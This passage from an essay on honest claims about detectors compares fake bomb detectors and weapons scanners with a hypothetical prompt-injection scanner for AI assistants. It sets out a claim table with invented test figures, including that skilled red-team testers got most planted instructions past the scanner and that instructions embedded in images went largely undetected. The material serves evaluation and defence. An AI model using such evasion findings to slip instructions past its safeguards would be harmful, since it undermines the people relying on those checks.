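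After a detector fails a test, the same claim may be made for a similar product. *Double Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* reports that the MOLE, from the same manufacturer as the GT200, found explosives in 6 of 20 trials, when guessing would give about 5. The manufacturer withdrew the MOLE, but a similar detector soon appeared, according to Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors* (2013). Buyers should therefore ask for tests of earlier products that work in the same way.

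Software tests need blinding as well. If the scanner's developer sees the test documents before choosing the threshold, or if reviewers know which documents the testers planted, the result may partly measure what those people knew.

### A form for an honest claim

An honest claim gives the buyer enough information to repeat the test and to recognise when the result no longer applies. The developer could rewrite "blocks 99% of prompt injections" as follows. The figures are invented, and each upper bound is at 95% confidence.

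| Part of the claim | Entry for the document scanner |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version 4.2, which reads only the text of a document |
| Threshold | The default setting, fixed before the tests |
| Sample and interval: attacks | It missed 3 of 300 collected instructions in plain text (1%, upper bound 2.6%). |
| Sample and interval: harmless documents | It flagged 5,000 of 1,000,000 documents from one company (0.5%, upper bound 0.51%). |
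| Attacker and budget | Five skilled testers knew the design and saw the scores. With up to 150 tries for each of 100 instructions, they got 60 past the scanner (60%, upper bound 68%). |
| Known failure modes | It missed 297 of 300 instructions in images. |
| Controls assumed | Other software removes images that contain words, and the assistant can't pay accounts the user hasn't approved. |
| Date | Tests in November 2026; the claim expires on 1 March 2027. |
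| What would withdraw the claim | A change to the scanner or its threshold, 14 or more misses in a repeat test on 300 new instructions from the same sources, or a published method that gets most instructions through in fewer than 10 tries |

The original sentence included only the most flattering of these results. It also used the wrong verb, because the scanner flags documents and other software decides whether to block them.

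The limit of 14 misses allows for chance. If the true miss rate were 2.6%, the highest rate compatible with the claim, a repeat test would produce 14 or more misses only about 3% of the time. A limit of four misses would often force the developer to withdraw a claim that was still true.

An advertisement has no room for the whole table, but it does have room for the main results:

> In November 2026, version 4.2 caught 297 of 300 planted instructions in plain text and falsely flagged 1 in 200 harmless documents. It doesn't read images. Skilled testers who could practise on it got 60 of 100 instructions through.

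The developer should link this to the full table and to the record of known failure modes.

### Buyers who need a yes or no

A headteacher deciding whether to buy a scanner may not know how to use a confidence bound. This is a good reason to give buyers a clear verdict, but the verdict has to be about a particular use. A company that can tolerate only 10 false alarms per million documents should reject the document scanner. Another company that only logs the flagged documents and searches the log after an incident could reasonably accept the same scanner on the same evidence.

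Buyers who can't judge the evidence themselves can rely on a laboratory or regulator to set a pass criterion for their kind of use. "Meets the 2026 criterion for email assistants that can't make payments" is a yes-or-no answer that people can check. If a product is described only as "secure", the buyer still has to find out what that covers.

Wanting a detector to work can also make people less critical of it. Persaud, quoted by ASIS International, suggests that the high stakes may have led users of the ADE 651 to ignore signs that it was fake, because otherwise they would have had to ask what the alternative was.

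### Qualifications that empty a claim

Developers can qualify a claim so heavily that buyers learn nothing from it. They should avoid qualifications that make the claim impossible to disprove, such as "up to 99%", "under normal conditions" and "no scanner is perfect". Qualifications such as "version 4.2" and "instructions in plain text" are useful because another laboratory can use them to check the result.

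Even a precise claim can become irrelevant. If attackers start putting most of their instructions in images, the figure for plain text will still be correct, but it will apply to a shrinking share of attacks. The developer should therefore put the most damaging limitation beside the headline figure, because the figure is misleading on its own if that limitation makes the product sound much worse.

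### Underclaiming

Underclaiming means stating less about a detector than the evidence supports, such as by dismissing a useful one because attackers can evade it. Herley regards a warning that a bad outcome "can" occur as a tautology, since it means only that anything a defence doesn't make impossible is possible. Showing that someone evaded the detector in 20 tries is much more informative, but it still doesn't show how often real attackers will evade it.

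Suppose that 2 of the 10 daily attacks come from people who have practised on the scanner and get through 60% of the time. The other 8 come from people who copy old attacks and get through 1% of the time. On average, about 1.3 attacks a day reach the assistant instead of 10. The critic is right that the scanner can be evaded, but it still stops 87% of attacks. But if practised attackers do nearly all the harm, the scanner prevents only about 40% of it. To settle the argument, the company needs to know who attacks it and what each kind of attacker can do.

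This defence wouldn't have helped McCormick, because the ADE 651 was no better than a guess, whereas the document scanner detects many attacks but misses others. Evolv's scanners are a less extreme case. In Rockford, Illinois, they found five knives but repeatedly flagged harmless items such as laptops, according to NBC Chicago. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that a Utah school district called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and said their arrival correlated strongly with a drop in weapons brought to school.

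Scanners that miss some knives could still deter students from bringing them, so one missed knife doesn't refute the district's claim of deterrence. But the correlation doesn't establish that claim, because weapons might have become rarer for other reasons. A better test would compare the district with similar schools that had no scanners or had ordinary metal detectors. The lease and the security staff cost about $320,000 a year, so the district should also ask what else that money could have bought.

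Critics should meet the same standard as developers. A critic of the document scanner could write that five skilled testers got 60 of 100 instructions past version 4.2 with up to 150 tries each, instead of writing that "it can be evaded". The critic should also report how many of those instructions led the assistant to do something harmful with the other controls on.
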